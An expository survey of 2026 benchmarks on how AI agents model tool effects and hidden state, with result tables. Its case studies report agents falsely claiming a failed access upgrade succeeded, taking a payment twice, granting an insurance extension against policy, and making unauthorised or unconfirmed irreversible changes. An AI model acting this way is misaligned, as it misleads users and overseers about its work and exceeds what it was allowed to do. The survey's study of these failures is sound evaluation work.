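*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests models on latent failures, which are errors that produce no feedback and so cannot be prevented by it. Its simulator represents a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, based on recipes from instruction websites. The 100 cooking tasks involve 27 actions on average. The model writes a complete plan, and the simulator runs it and reports two kinds of error. An immediate failure is an action whose preconditions are not met, such as trying to pick up an egg while holding a bowl. The simulator finds most latent failures by inspecting the final state for problems like contaminated food or an oven that is still on.

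Contamination is a typical silent effect. An agent cuts raw chicken on a board and cooks it, then cuts vegetables for a salad on the same board. Every action succeeds. The rule for putting something on a surface works roughly like this:

```
put_on(item, surface)
  needs:  the agent is holding the item
  adds:   the item is on the surface; the agent's hands are empty
  also:   raw meat or unwashed vegetables contaminate the surface
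          a contaminated surface contaminates other food placed on it
```

No later action requires a clean board, so no action fails. Once the salad is contaminated, no later step in the plan can fix it. An agent that sends a record before editing it makes a similar mistake, but it gets an error when it tries to edit. Here, the meal is served and the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong.

The prompt gave the models only part of these rules. It listed the arguments, preconditions and effects of every action, and the properties, state and location of every object. But in the published examples of the action definitions, *put_on* has only the effects on the "adds" line. The rule for spreading contamination is in the simulator's code. The prompt listed chicken as raw and a protein, and the models apparently had to infer how contamination spreads from general knowledge of food hygiene.

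The table shows how many of the 100 plans contained each type of failure, and how many latent failures there were per plan. The last column gives the result of prompting for foresight.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Latent failures per plan | With foresight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
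| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 1.09 | 0.92 |

No model produced error-free plans more than 17% of the time, and 29–56% of plans had at least one latent failure, depending on the model. The most common cause was the spread of contamination. Models also omitted precautions that recipes rarely include, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking the egg, and left appliances on after the food was ready. The appliance failures differ slightly from contamination because the model had to infer part of the goal. The prompt included instructions for switching appliances off, but the task didn't specify that they had to be off at the end.

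Some of the immediate failures would do no harm in a real kitchen, such as opening a fridge that is already open or washing an object that is already clean (*wash* requires a dirty object). According to the published algorithm, the simulator records an unmet precondition and then applies the action anyway, so one forgotten step can lead to several failures. The share of plans with any failure is therefore easier to interpret than the number of failures per plan, though it still gives a harmless failure the same weight as one that could cause food poisoning.

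Letting GPT-5.4 see the state after each step cut its immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and the share of plans without errors fell from 13% to 10%. The agent would have looked nearly perfect on a benchmark that counted only refused calls. Lu, Zhang and Zhang attribute the increase in latent failures to the extra actions that agents take when they replan, each of which could contaminate something.

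### What the foresight prompt changed

The foresight prompt tells the model to simulate each action before committing to it, considering what it is holding, whether the preconditions are met, what will change, whether the action creates a hazard, and whether everything will be safe at the end. With this prompt, the number of error-free plans rose from 13 to 54 for GPT-5.4 and from 11 to 52 for Claude Opus 4.6. Latent failures per plan fell by 69% and 72%, respectively.

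These gains can't all be credited to foresight, because the prompt names some of the hazards that the simulator checks for, including using one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables. The researchers also gave these two models more reasoning than in the baseline. GPT-5.4 went from low to high reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from no extended reasoning to a setting that lets the model determine how much to use. The other four models kept their baseline settings, and their latent failures fell by only 16–26%.

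A further experiment with GPT-5.4 tested the parts of the prompt separately. Instructions to track the state reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13. Instructions to check for hazards cut latent failures to 0.55 but left immediate failures at 1.57. This result would be expected if the definitions omit the contamination rule, because a model that carefully applies only the listed effects will correctly predict everything except the contamination.

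Another method had the model write a plan and then review it against a checklist that also named hazards such as unwashed hands and stoves left on. This lowered latent failures to 0.40 per plan for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6. So the stronger models probably had the necessary knowledge of hygiene but often didn't apply it until the prompt mentioned it. Such a checklist is of limited help with unfamiliar tools, because whoever writes it must already know their silent effects.

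### Why good puzzle scores and bad kitchen scores can both be right

The rules of a PDDL puzzle include everything that can go wrong. Some of the competition domains contain mistakes that an agent can't undo. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and can't go back for one left behind. No precondition stops the worker from walking past a spanner, so this is a latent failure too. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 still solved all 45 tasks with ordinary names. Picking up every spanner is an easy strategy to find, but a model has to work out from the rules that it is necessary. A model reading the definition of *put_on* has no similar clue about the chopping board.

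The prompt listed the preconditions, so missing rules can't explain the immediate failures. The length of the plans explains some of them. If errors are independent and each action has a 94% chance of being correct, only about 19% of 27-action plans would be free of errors. But the competition plans were often longer, and a 50% chance of getting 200 steps right requires about 99.7% accuracy per step.

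The amount of reasoning is a more likely cause. In the baseline kitchen test, GPT-5.4 reasoned at low effort, Claude Opus 4.6 had no extended reasoning, and outputs were limited to 10,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 60,000 tokens on a single puzzle. The plans also differ. A long puzzle plan often repeats a short routine, while a recipe calls for many different actions. Written recipes also leave out most of the small steps that the simulator requires, such as putting down the bowl before picking up the egg, so a model that imitates recipes will leave them out too.

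The two studies have no model in common, so the size of each influence is still unknown. The simplest test would be to run one model on the kitchen tasks twice, with the same amount of reasoning and no list of hazards, and include the contamination rule in the definitions for only one run. If the model made contaminated salads only in the run without the rule, it had lacked the rule, but if it made them in both runs, it had failed to apply a rule it was given.

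## Simulated software that keeps its state

In real work, an agent rarely gets a full list of its tools' preconditions and effects. It has the tools, perhaps a policy manual, and a person with a request, and it learns the rest from the results of its calls. Researchers recreate these conditions with simulated business or phone software that keeps its database between calls. These tests are closer to real work than planning puzzles are, but their scores are harder to interpret. An agent can fail because it was wrong about what a tool did, broke a policy, misunderstood the user or never asked for a fact it needed.

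### How a sandbox works

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, Thinkingbox. It simulates five invented businesses: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The insurer's database has 72 rows across 14 tables. The agent gets 19 tools that read the database, 14 that change it, and a policy manual of about 2,500 words. The sandbox resets the database to the same starting records before each attempt.

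Another language model plays the customer. Its opening message is fixed and often leaves out something the agent needs. The customer model has a private list of facts, such as an email address or a date of birth, which it should reveal only when the agent asks. The customer model can't see the agent's tool calls or the database. The conversation ends when the agent declares the work finished or after ten follow-up messages from the customer.

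As in τ-bench, a program then compares the final database with the one correct version for that task. In 30 of the 507 tasks, a language model also judges whether the final message meets a requirement, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel. In the other 477, an agent could make the right changes, describe them wrongly to the customer and still pass.

The code of each tool enforces its preconditions, whether or not the description mentions them. *ToolSandbox* (2024) made such unstated dependencies a central part of its test. It has 34 tools and 1,032 scenarios, according to *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026). A phone scenario of this kind might begin with a request to text a friend. Mobile service is off, and the phone is in a low-battery mode that prevents anyone from turning it on. The agent has to make four calls:

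1. look up the friend's number;
2. turn off low-battery mode;
3. turn on mobile service;
4. send the message.

The request mentions only the last of these. An agent with a good world model would check the phone's settings and make the calls in this order. Another agent could also succeed by trying to send the message, reading an error about mobile service, trying to turn the service on, reading an error about the battery, and working backwards from there.

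*ToolSandbox* scores a run against milestones, events that must occur, and minefields, events that must not. In the phone scenario, the milestones could be turning on mobile service and sending the right text to the right number. Texting someone else could be a minefield, and hitting it would reduce the score to zero. In some scenarios the researchers withhold a tool that the task needs, and the agent should recognise that it can't finish. These scores, like a final-state check, don't show whether the agent foresaw a hidden precondition.

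*ToolSandbox* and τ-bench appeared in 2024, and later sandboxes borrow heavily from them. Their original scores are now out of date. GPT-4o, one of the best models of that year, completed fewer than half of the tasks in τ-bench.

### Twenty attempts at each task

Li and colleagues ran each of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks 20 times with every model. The table shows five of the 18 models. The last three columns give the number of tasks that a model passed in all 20 attempts, in only some and in none.

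| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | All 20 | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

A fall from 66.50% to 47.53% may look like a serious lack of reliability, but it is remarkably small for 20 attempts. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, and its attempts were independent, its pass^20 would be

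$$0.665^{20} \approx 0.0003 = 0.03\%$$

Its actual score is over a thousand times higher, so its chance of passing must differ greatly from task to task. Claude Opus 5 tends either to succeed reliably on a task or to fail it every time: 62% of its roughly 3,400 failed attempts came from the 106 tasks it never passed. Kimi K3 can solve nearly every task but often doesn't, and the 31 tasks it never passed account for only 14% of its failures.

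The published pass^20 scores slightly understate the difference. The stated method raises each task's success rate to the twentieth power, so a task passed in 19 of 20 attempts still counts as 0.36 of a pass. Kimi K3 passed only 13.4% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5's score equals the share of tasks it always passed, 241 of 507.

An agent that fails the same task 20 times may misunderstand a tool or policy in a way that retrying won't correct. An error in the answer key would produce the same pattern, since each task accepts only one final database. But Kimi K3 passed all but 31 of the tasks at least once, so at least 75 of the 106 that Claude Opus 5 never passed are possible. Failures that occur on only some attempts are less likely to reflect such a misunderstanding, and some of that variation comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes between attempts.

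The scores also differ sharply between businesses. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of attempts in the shop but 50% in the hotel chain, where GPT-5.4 passed 68%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 69% in the shop and 8% at the car insurer. General programming ability explains little of these differences. On HumanEval+, a test of writing short Python functions, eight of the models scored between 91% and 95%, while their pass@1 on Thinkingbox ranged from 19% to 67%.

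### Wrong beliefs, broken policies and failed conversations

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 models on 555 tasks in customer service, payments, travel and other kinds of business. Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover the calls the agent must make, their arguments and order, the final message, the resulting records, and anything the agent must not do. A run passes only if it meets every check.

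Success on *CRM-Agent-Bench* ranged from 64.32% for GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 83.60% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.70%, compared with 66.50% on Thinkingbox. The tasks differ, so the gap has no single explanation, but Thinkingbox's stricter checking likely contributes. Thinkingbox compares the whole database every time, while only 200 of the 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* check any records, and those checks cover only the fields that the task lists.

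Here too, failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Over three rounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 85.53% of the tasks on average and 78.20% in all three. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed only about 63% in all three rounds.

Neither study sorts its failures by what the agent believed. Banerjee and colleagues sort them by the check that failed. For every model, the most common failure was a missing required call, which accounts for 54 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 91 failures. An agent might omit a call because it thinks the step is already complete or because it doesn't know that the policy requires the call. The harness could also be responsible, because at each turn it uses the tested model to sort the user's message into a category and then offers only the tools for that category. A wrong choice can hide the tool the agent needs.

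Li and colleagues give each failure one of four labels, based on visible signs in the record of the run. On average, 80% of failures have the label "tool usage", which covers errors, unmet preconditions and unsuccessful searches from which the agent didn't recover. The share is 96% for Claude Opus 5. The labels follow a fixed order with "tool usage" first, so if an agent fails to recover from an error and also breaks a policy, only the error counts. The high shares therefore don't establish that most failures involve ignorance of the tools, and the researchers describe the labels as signs, not causes.

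The two studies describe these five runs in detail. The last column gives the most likely kind of mistake in each.

| Request | What the agent did | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade an employee's access from read-only | Tried to grant the new access, got an error, and said it had succeeded | State |
| Take a payment | Took it, later denied having done so, and took it again | State |
| Extend an overdue insurance payment | Saw that the customer had already used the maximum of two extensions, and granted a third | Policy |
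| Give the status of a support ticket | Found the ticket but didn't put it on hold, as the policy on missing parcels required | Policy |
| Give the status of an order | Asked for an unnecessary PIN, tried a wrong one 18 times, and never reported the status it had found | Dialogue |

In the first run, the tool required that the employee not already have access to the application, a precondition its name didn't reveal. The agent needed to remove the read-only access, grant the higher level and record the change in a ticket. It had looked up the existing access, and it received an error message saying that the employee already had some. Not knowing the precondition could explain the refused call, but not why the agent then told the employee that the upgrade had gone through. The agent failed to update its understanding of the state after a clear result.

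In the second run, a false belief caused harm even though no call was refused. All four steps of the payment succeeded, including the award of 155 loyalty points. When the customer asked for details that the tools hadn't returned, the agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier result. It later repeated all four steps, taking a second payment and raising the loyalty balance to 310 points. The checks on calls, arguments, order and the final message all passed, and only the check on the loyalty balance detected the mistake.

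The insurance run is different because the agent had the relevant fact. It looked up the two earlier extensions, wrote them into a ticket and then used a tool that worked exactly as expected. A better model of the tools would not have helped. The PIN in the last run came from the simulated customer, who had invented it, so part of that failure lies outside the agent. (That run used an earlier version of the test and doesn't count towards the published scores.)

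An agent can also avoid a mistake by checking a precondition before it acts. In another run from *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a customer with 180 dollars asked to transfer 1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a validation tool, which reported insufficient funds, and told the customer. The customer changed the amount to 50 dollars, and the agent validated the new amount and made the transfer. Checking this way requires a tool that can test the condition without changing anything.

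Agents seldom fail by doing something explicitly forbidden. On the 165 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* that include at least one prohibition, the models obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. In nearly three quarters of the failed runs, they broke no prohibition, so most failures came from leaving out or mishandling required work.

Many failed runs look successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures from 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed something, the last tool had returned no error and the conversation had ended normally. The database comparison found an extra, unintended change in 43% of the failures.

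### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent can leave a customer's database wrong because it misunderstood a tool, or because it understood the tool but used it without permission. *Task Success Is Not Enough* comes closer to isolating the second problem because its prompts contain the full starting state of the simulated email, calendar and tickets, so the agent has no hidden records to discover.

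Across 11 models, 89.2% of runs met the goal and 15.2% contained an unauthorised change. Ambiguous requests caused a large share of these changes. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two with that subject. The prompt included an instruction to ask about ambiguous requests, but the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs with such requests. Unauthorised changes occurred in 8.4% of the other runs.

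The ambiguous tasks also affect the headline finding that 12.8% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change. These tasks have no goal for the agent to meet, so every run on them counts as successful in that respect. On tasks with a definite goal, only 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does the requested work and something extra.

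Connections between records seem to make such mistakes more common. Agents made an unauthorised change in 9% of runs when the target was isolated, 22% when it belonged to an email thread, a recurring series or a set of linked tickets, and 21% when related items existed in other tools. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on the internal ticket for the incident. It correctly identifies the connection but wrongly treats the request as covering both.

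The goal rate does little to predict unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes, at 5.5%.

One possible remedy is to tell agents more plainly what kind of change each tool makes. Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which each of 18 tools has one of four labels, and each label comes with a rule of conduct.

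| Label | What a call does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result without using the state | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state | Find events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

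Each tool also has a list of the records it reads and changes, and a flag for whether repeating a call is harmless. With this information, a program can check the log of a run without a human or a language model as judge. It looks for irreversible calls that the user hasn't confirmed, repeated calls that duplicate an action, and changes made without first reading the affected record.

By default, the agent doesn't see any of these labels, but the system prompt states the main rules, including that the agent must confirm anything irreversible. The base model still deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times on one set of test tasks. Training on EffectWorld raised the success rate of a version of Qwen3-4B from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% with shopping tools it had never seen.

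Because the habit of asking for confirmation had carried over only partly to the shopping tools, Kovalenko and Redchych then added the labels to the tool descriptions. On unfamiliar tools, this changed how often the model asked for confirmation "only a little". Labelling a tool as destructive therefore did not reliably lead the model to treat it as destructive, even with the rule in the prompt. The experiments used models with at most about four billion parameters, and the leading models may respond better to the labels.

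The labels are as coarse as the protocol's own annotations, so even a model that obeyed them would not learn from them that *edit* cancels an approval.

### Long chains of tools

In the sandboxes described so far, agents can often guess how the tools depend on each other, because refunds and hotel bookings are familiar. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) removes this advantage by generating artificial functions with a hidden network of dependencies. To compute a target value, the agent might need the output of function C, which takes a value from B, which takes a value from A. The agent has to infer this order and ignore functions that don't help. The researchers can make the chain longer or add distractions, and the tasks can't have appeared in the training data because they are newly generated.

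Each function needs the right input as its precondition and supplies a new value as its effect. This is simpler than the record example, where one call can undo the result of another, but success still fell sharply as the chains grew longer. GPT-5 did much better than the other models available in 2025.

The stronger models often made calls that fitted the schema but contained a wrong or outdated value from an earlier step. An agent that has lost track of the current state in this way may still choose the right function to call next, so checking the order of its calls would not reveal the mistake. In software that accepts any valid identifier, this mistake could change the wrong customer's record without producing an error.

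*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the chain harder to find by offering far more tools than an agent can see at once. Its 327 retail tasks draw on 1,665 tools. The agent has to search for tools, call them to get intermediate information, and use that information to find and call further tools.

The researchers can also block some tools on the most direct route, though at least one working route always remains. A blocked tool may return an error, fail silently, or be replaced by a misleading alternative whose description sounds right. An error signals that the agent should look elsewhere. When a tool fails silently, the agent has to notice that the result lacks what it needs, which it can do only if it has some expectation of what the tool should have produced. A model that treats every normal-looking reply as success will continue along a route that can't reach the goal.

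Models that uncovered more intermediate information usually completed more tasks, but searching more often was not enough, because some kept returning to unhelpful tools. Liu and colleagues also found that models mostly searched for tools that could use the information they already had, and less often worked backwards from the goal to the information the final step would require. Planning programs can search in both directions, and working backwards is often quicker when many tools are available but few lead to the goal.

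An agent may score low on *PlanBench-XL* because its search didn't return the right tool, because it chose badly among the results, or because it gave a tool invalid arguments. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model misunderstands the effects of the tools it did find.

### Calls that set off other changes

In many companies, one change to a database triggers others. An administrator may have written a rule that assigns a ticket, alters a user's permissions or starts an approval process whenever a certain field changes. The tool that made the first change usually reports only that this change succeeded.

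Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested agents in a practice version of ServiceNow, a widely used system for managing IT and other office services. It contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, none of which the agent can see. One of the study's examples involves two workflows:

- when someone receives equipment and then has more than three items, their security clearance falls by one level;
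- when someone's clearance changes, the system takes back any equipment that requires a higher level.

Suppose a user has clearance level 3 and three items, and the agent must assign them two laptops that each require level 3. Company policy forbids giving anyone equipment above their clearance. The first assignment is allowed, but it brings the user's total to four items, so their clearance drops to 2. The second workflow then removes the laptop from the user, along with any other item that requires level 3. When the agent assigns the second laptop, it breaks the policy because the user no longer has the necessary clearance, but both assignment calls return a success message.

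The effect of assigning a laptop depends on how many items the user already has, and it makes a precondition of the next assignment false. An agent could know everything in the tool's description and still predict the wrong state.

Fifty of the study's tasks each required about 13 actions and contained a trap of this kind. The researchers ran these tasks in two ways. In one, the agent saw only the usual replies from its tools. In the other, it also saw a log of every field that changed after each call, but not the rules that caused the changes. The table shows how often each model reached the goal, and how often it did so without breaking a policy.

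| Model | Goal, replies only | Goal within policy, replies only | Goal, with log | Goal within policy, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |

With ordinary replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 of the 50 tasks, but it avoided breaking a policy in only two of those. The log raised that number to 15. Missing information was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it, because even with the log the model broke a policy in nearly half of the tasks where it reached the goal. The logs were long (one update to an incident produced 88 entries), and the models often lost track of which changes affected which user. No model recognised the tasks that had become impossible, although the prompt included an instruction to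 report them.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there are few tasks. The tasks come from ten templates with five versions each, so one misunderstood workflow can affect several results. The models date from late 2025, so their scores don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

Gupta and colleagues call the main weakness "dynamics blindness" and also tested it directly by giving models a series of calls and asking which database fields would change. The models' lists overlapped with the correct ones by 18–22% on average, and they got every change right in at most 9% of cases. The prompt contained the structure of the tables, descriptions of the tools and some examples, but not the workflows. A model couldn't work out from general knowledge about offices that a fourth piece of equipment lowers someone's clearance. The low scores therefore show that the models couldn't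 guess these rules, but not that they would have misapplied them if told.

An agent without the log can still protect itself by reading the user's clearance again before assigning the second laptop. It needs to know only that an earlier reading may be out of date, not why the clearance fell. This works when the agent knows which field to check and nothing irreversible has happened yet. To predict the change before making it, the agent would have to learn the rule, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that it make trial calls to find out what triggers each workflow.

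## Tools whose rules must be discovered

An agent has to experiment to find out what triggers a hidden workflow. Ordinary office simulations don't show how well it can do this, because it can guess many of their rules. To test learning instead of recall, researchers hide the rules and remove the clues. Some give the tools random names, as in the renamed planning puzzles, but withhold the definitions. Others invent rules that contradict common sense. An agent that gets steadily better at such tasks is probably learning from the results of its own calls.

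Suppose the record's three tools are named *fn_1*, *fn_2* and *fn_3*, and each returns only "ok" or "error". The agent can reset the record to its starting state, open and approved, at any time.

| Calls after a reset | Replies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| fn_3, fn_3 | ok, error | perhaps every tool works only once |
| fn_1, fn_1 | ok, ok | no; *fn_3* seems to remove something it needs |
| fn_1, fn_3 | ok, error | *fn_1* removes something *fn_3* needs |
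| fn_1, fn_2, fn_3 | ok, ok, ok | *fn_2* restores what *fn_1* removed |
| fn_3, fn_1 | ok, error | *fn_3* removes something *fn_1* needs |
| fn_3, fn_2 | ok, error | *fn_3* removes something *fn_2* needs |

The agent tries something, forms a hypothesis, makes a call that could disprove it, and revises the hypothesis. After 13 calls, it knows that *fn_3* must come last and that *fn_2* must come between *fn_1* and *fn_3*. It has worked out how editing, approving and sending depend on each other without knowing that the tools perform these actions. It can't discover that *fn_1* marks the record as edited, because no tool depends on that fact and it doesn't appear in the replies.

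### Exploring, inferring and applying

An agent can go wrong at three points in this process. It may never call *fn_3* after *fn_1*, so it never sees the refusal. It may see the refusal but conclude that *fn_3* is unreliable. Or it may write down the correct rule and break it in the next task. All three agents fail the task, so the final score doesn't show whether an agent failed to explore, to infer the rule or to apply it.

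Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, define three rates that partly separate these failures:

$$G_1 = 1-\Pr(I \mid D), \qquad G_2 = 1-\Pr(Q \mid I), \qquad G_3 = 1-\Pr(U \mid Q, O)$$

$D$ means the agent has seen the tool's documentation, $I$ means it investigates a particular condition of the tool, and $Q$ means it obtains usable evidence about that condition. $O$ means a later task gives the agent an occasion to use the evidence, and $U$ means it then acts correctly. Suppose an agent has read about tools with 100 conditions, investigates 80 of them, and gets usable evidence about 60. If each of those 60 comes up once in a later task and the agent handles 45 correctly, $G_1$ is 0.20 and the other two rates are 0.25.

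These rates are based on evidence, not on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that misreads a clear result and one that understands it but doesn't act on it both add to $G_3$. To tell them apart, an experimenter can ask what the agent believes, or supply the true rules and see whether it then succeeds. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 text games with hidden rules and goals, includes the second check, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules of each game to measure how much easier the games became.

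### Tools with random names

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 28 tools for operating a simulated computer, such as by listing a directory or contacting another machine. Each tool has a random name, such as *fn_efc8*, and no description. If the agent calls a tool with the wrong arguments, the error message lists the right ones, but under names like *arg_0*. Even the words for success and failure are random. Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the episode have plain names.

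An episode consists of five tasks, such as finding a corrupted log file and submitting its ID. The agent can take up to 100 actions per task and completes the episode only if it solves all five. Because several tasks can use the same tool, an agent that remembers what it has learned needs fewer actions in later tasks.

The researchers also tested three difficulties. With drift, a quarter of the names switch to different tools between tasks. With random failures, 15% of valid calls time out. With a time limit, the agent must finish some tasks within ten actions of a certain call. The table shows the share of 20 episodes that each model completed.

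| Model | Plain names | Random names | Random + drift | Random + failures | Random + time limit | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% | 26% | 19% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 65% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
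| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The study's headline result is that average completion falls from 93% with plain names to 3% with all four difficulties at once. Random names alone lower it to 32%, which accounts for 61 of those 90 percentage points. Almost none of the models scored near that 32% average. Nine of the 15 completed at most 10% of episodes with random names, while three completed all of them, so a different choice of models would have given a very different average. Those three show that the best models can work out what unfamiliar tools do.

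The 3% also makes the combined test look harder than it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed only a quarter of the episodes but solved an average of 4.05 of the five tasks.

These scores provide little evidence about whether an agent can discover a tool's effects, because the 28 tools only retrieve or compute information. None of them changes the simulated computer, so no call can undo the result of another. The agent has to discover what each tool is and which arguments it needs. An agent with a perfect score might still fail to discover that editing a record cancels its approval.

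### Learning over repeated attempts

In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the actions do change the state. Its 20 text games have rules that are new or counterintuitive. In one, the player gets promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. The agent gets a goal and a list of possible actions, plays the same game several times, and can use what it learned in earlier episodes. Ten games are identical in every episode, while the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the underlying rules.

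Each score is a percentage of a reference score, which is usually the best possible score or an estimate of it. Let $z_{r,t}$ be the score in episode $t$ of trial $r$, and $y_t$ the average over the trials, normally three. With $R$ trials of $T$ episodes, the four measures for a game are:

$$\text{Max} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\max_t z_{r,t}, \qquad \text{Mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t$$

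$$\text{Learning gain} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t-\sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t\right), \qquad k=\min(3,\lfloor T/2\rfloor)$$

$$\text{Learning slope} = \text{slope of the best straight line through } y_1,\dots,y_T$$

Suppose an agent's average scores over five episodes are 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90. The Mean is 50, and the slope is 17 points per episode. The learning gain is also 50, because the last two episodes average 75 and the first two average 25. An agent that scored 90 every time would have a learning gain and slope of zero, even though it might have worked out the rules during its first game. Readers therefore need to consider the two learning measures alongside the Mean.

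Most games last five episodes, but five harder ones last ten and count three times as much in the overall averages. OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses built for programming.

| Player | Mean | Max | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 61.0 | 80.1 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 56.1 | 76.2 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 51.1 | 72.5 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
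| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 53.8 | 74.5 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.3 | 81.8 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Best human in each game | 53.5 | 84.3 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Top five humans in each game | 47.1 | 75.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All humans | 31.2 | 43.6 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top human players reach higher peak scores than the agents. Their "best human" is a composite of the students with the highest Max in each game, whereas each agent's Max is an average over trials. Choosing the best of 21 to 30 players for each game inflates the human figure. The average student scored 43.6, below ten of the 11 models in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher Mean than the selected players. However, the agents could write code and the students couldn't, which is a large advantage in games that require calculation.

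Max is also weak evidence of learning between episodes. In a simpler harness that kept no memory of earlier episodes, Claude Opus 5 still had a Max of 53.4, although its learning gain was −5.1. A player can get a high Max by working things out within one episode or by being lucky once in five or ten attempts.

### Giving up or exploring too little

Models failed in *ScrambleToolBench* for different reasons. In every episode that GPT-5.4 failed with random names, it ended the episode itself, while Claude Sonnet 5 almost always kept going until it ran out of actions. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of the episodes with random names and gave up in the rest. At high effort it completed all of them, so it could evidently discover how the tools worked but had stopped too soon at low effort.

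Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration without giving the agent a task at all. They put agents in a simulated household, a science laboratory and a crafting game, with up to 100 actions to find out as much as possible. Each world has a list of $M$ checkpoints, such as locations, objects, the ways an object can be used, and hidden constraints. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage is the share the agent finds:

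$$\mathrm{ECC} = \frac{\text{checkpoints found}}{M}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 49.3% and the small model Qwen3-4B 28.5%. After training that rewarded only completed tasks, Qwen3-4B found 18.8%. Such training can make an agent worse at investigating new surroundings even as it improves at familiar tasks.

To test whether the exploration was useful, the researchers gave each model's notes to the same untrained Qwen3-4B agent and measured its success rate on tasks. Compared with no exploration, notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Notes from three untrained open models, whose exploration was brief or repetitive, lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Coverage doesn't directly measure understanding, because a checkpoint can count as soon as the agent observes it, whatever the agent concludes.

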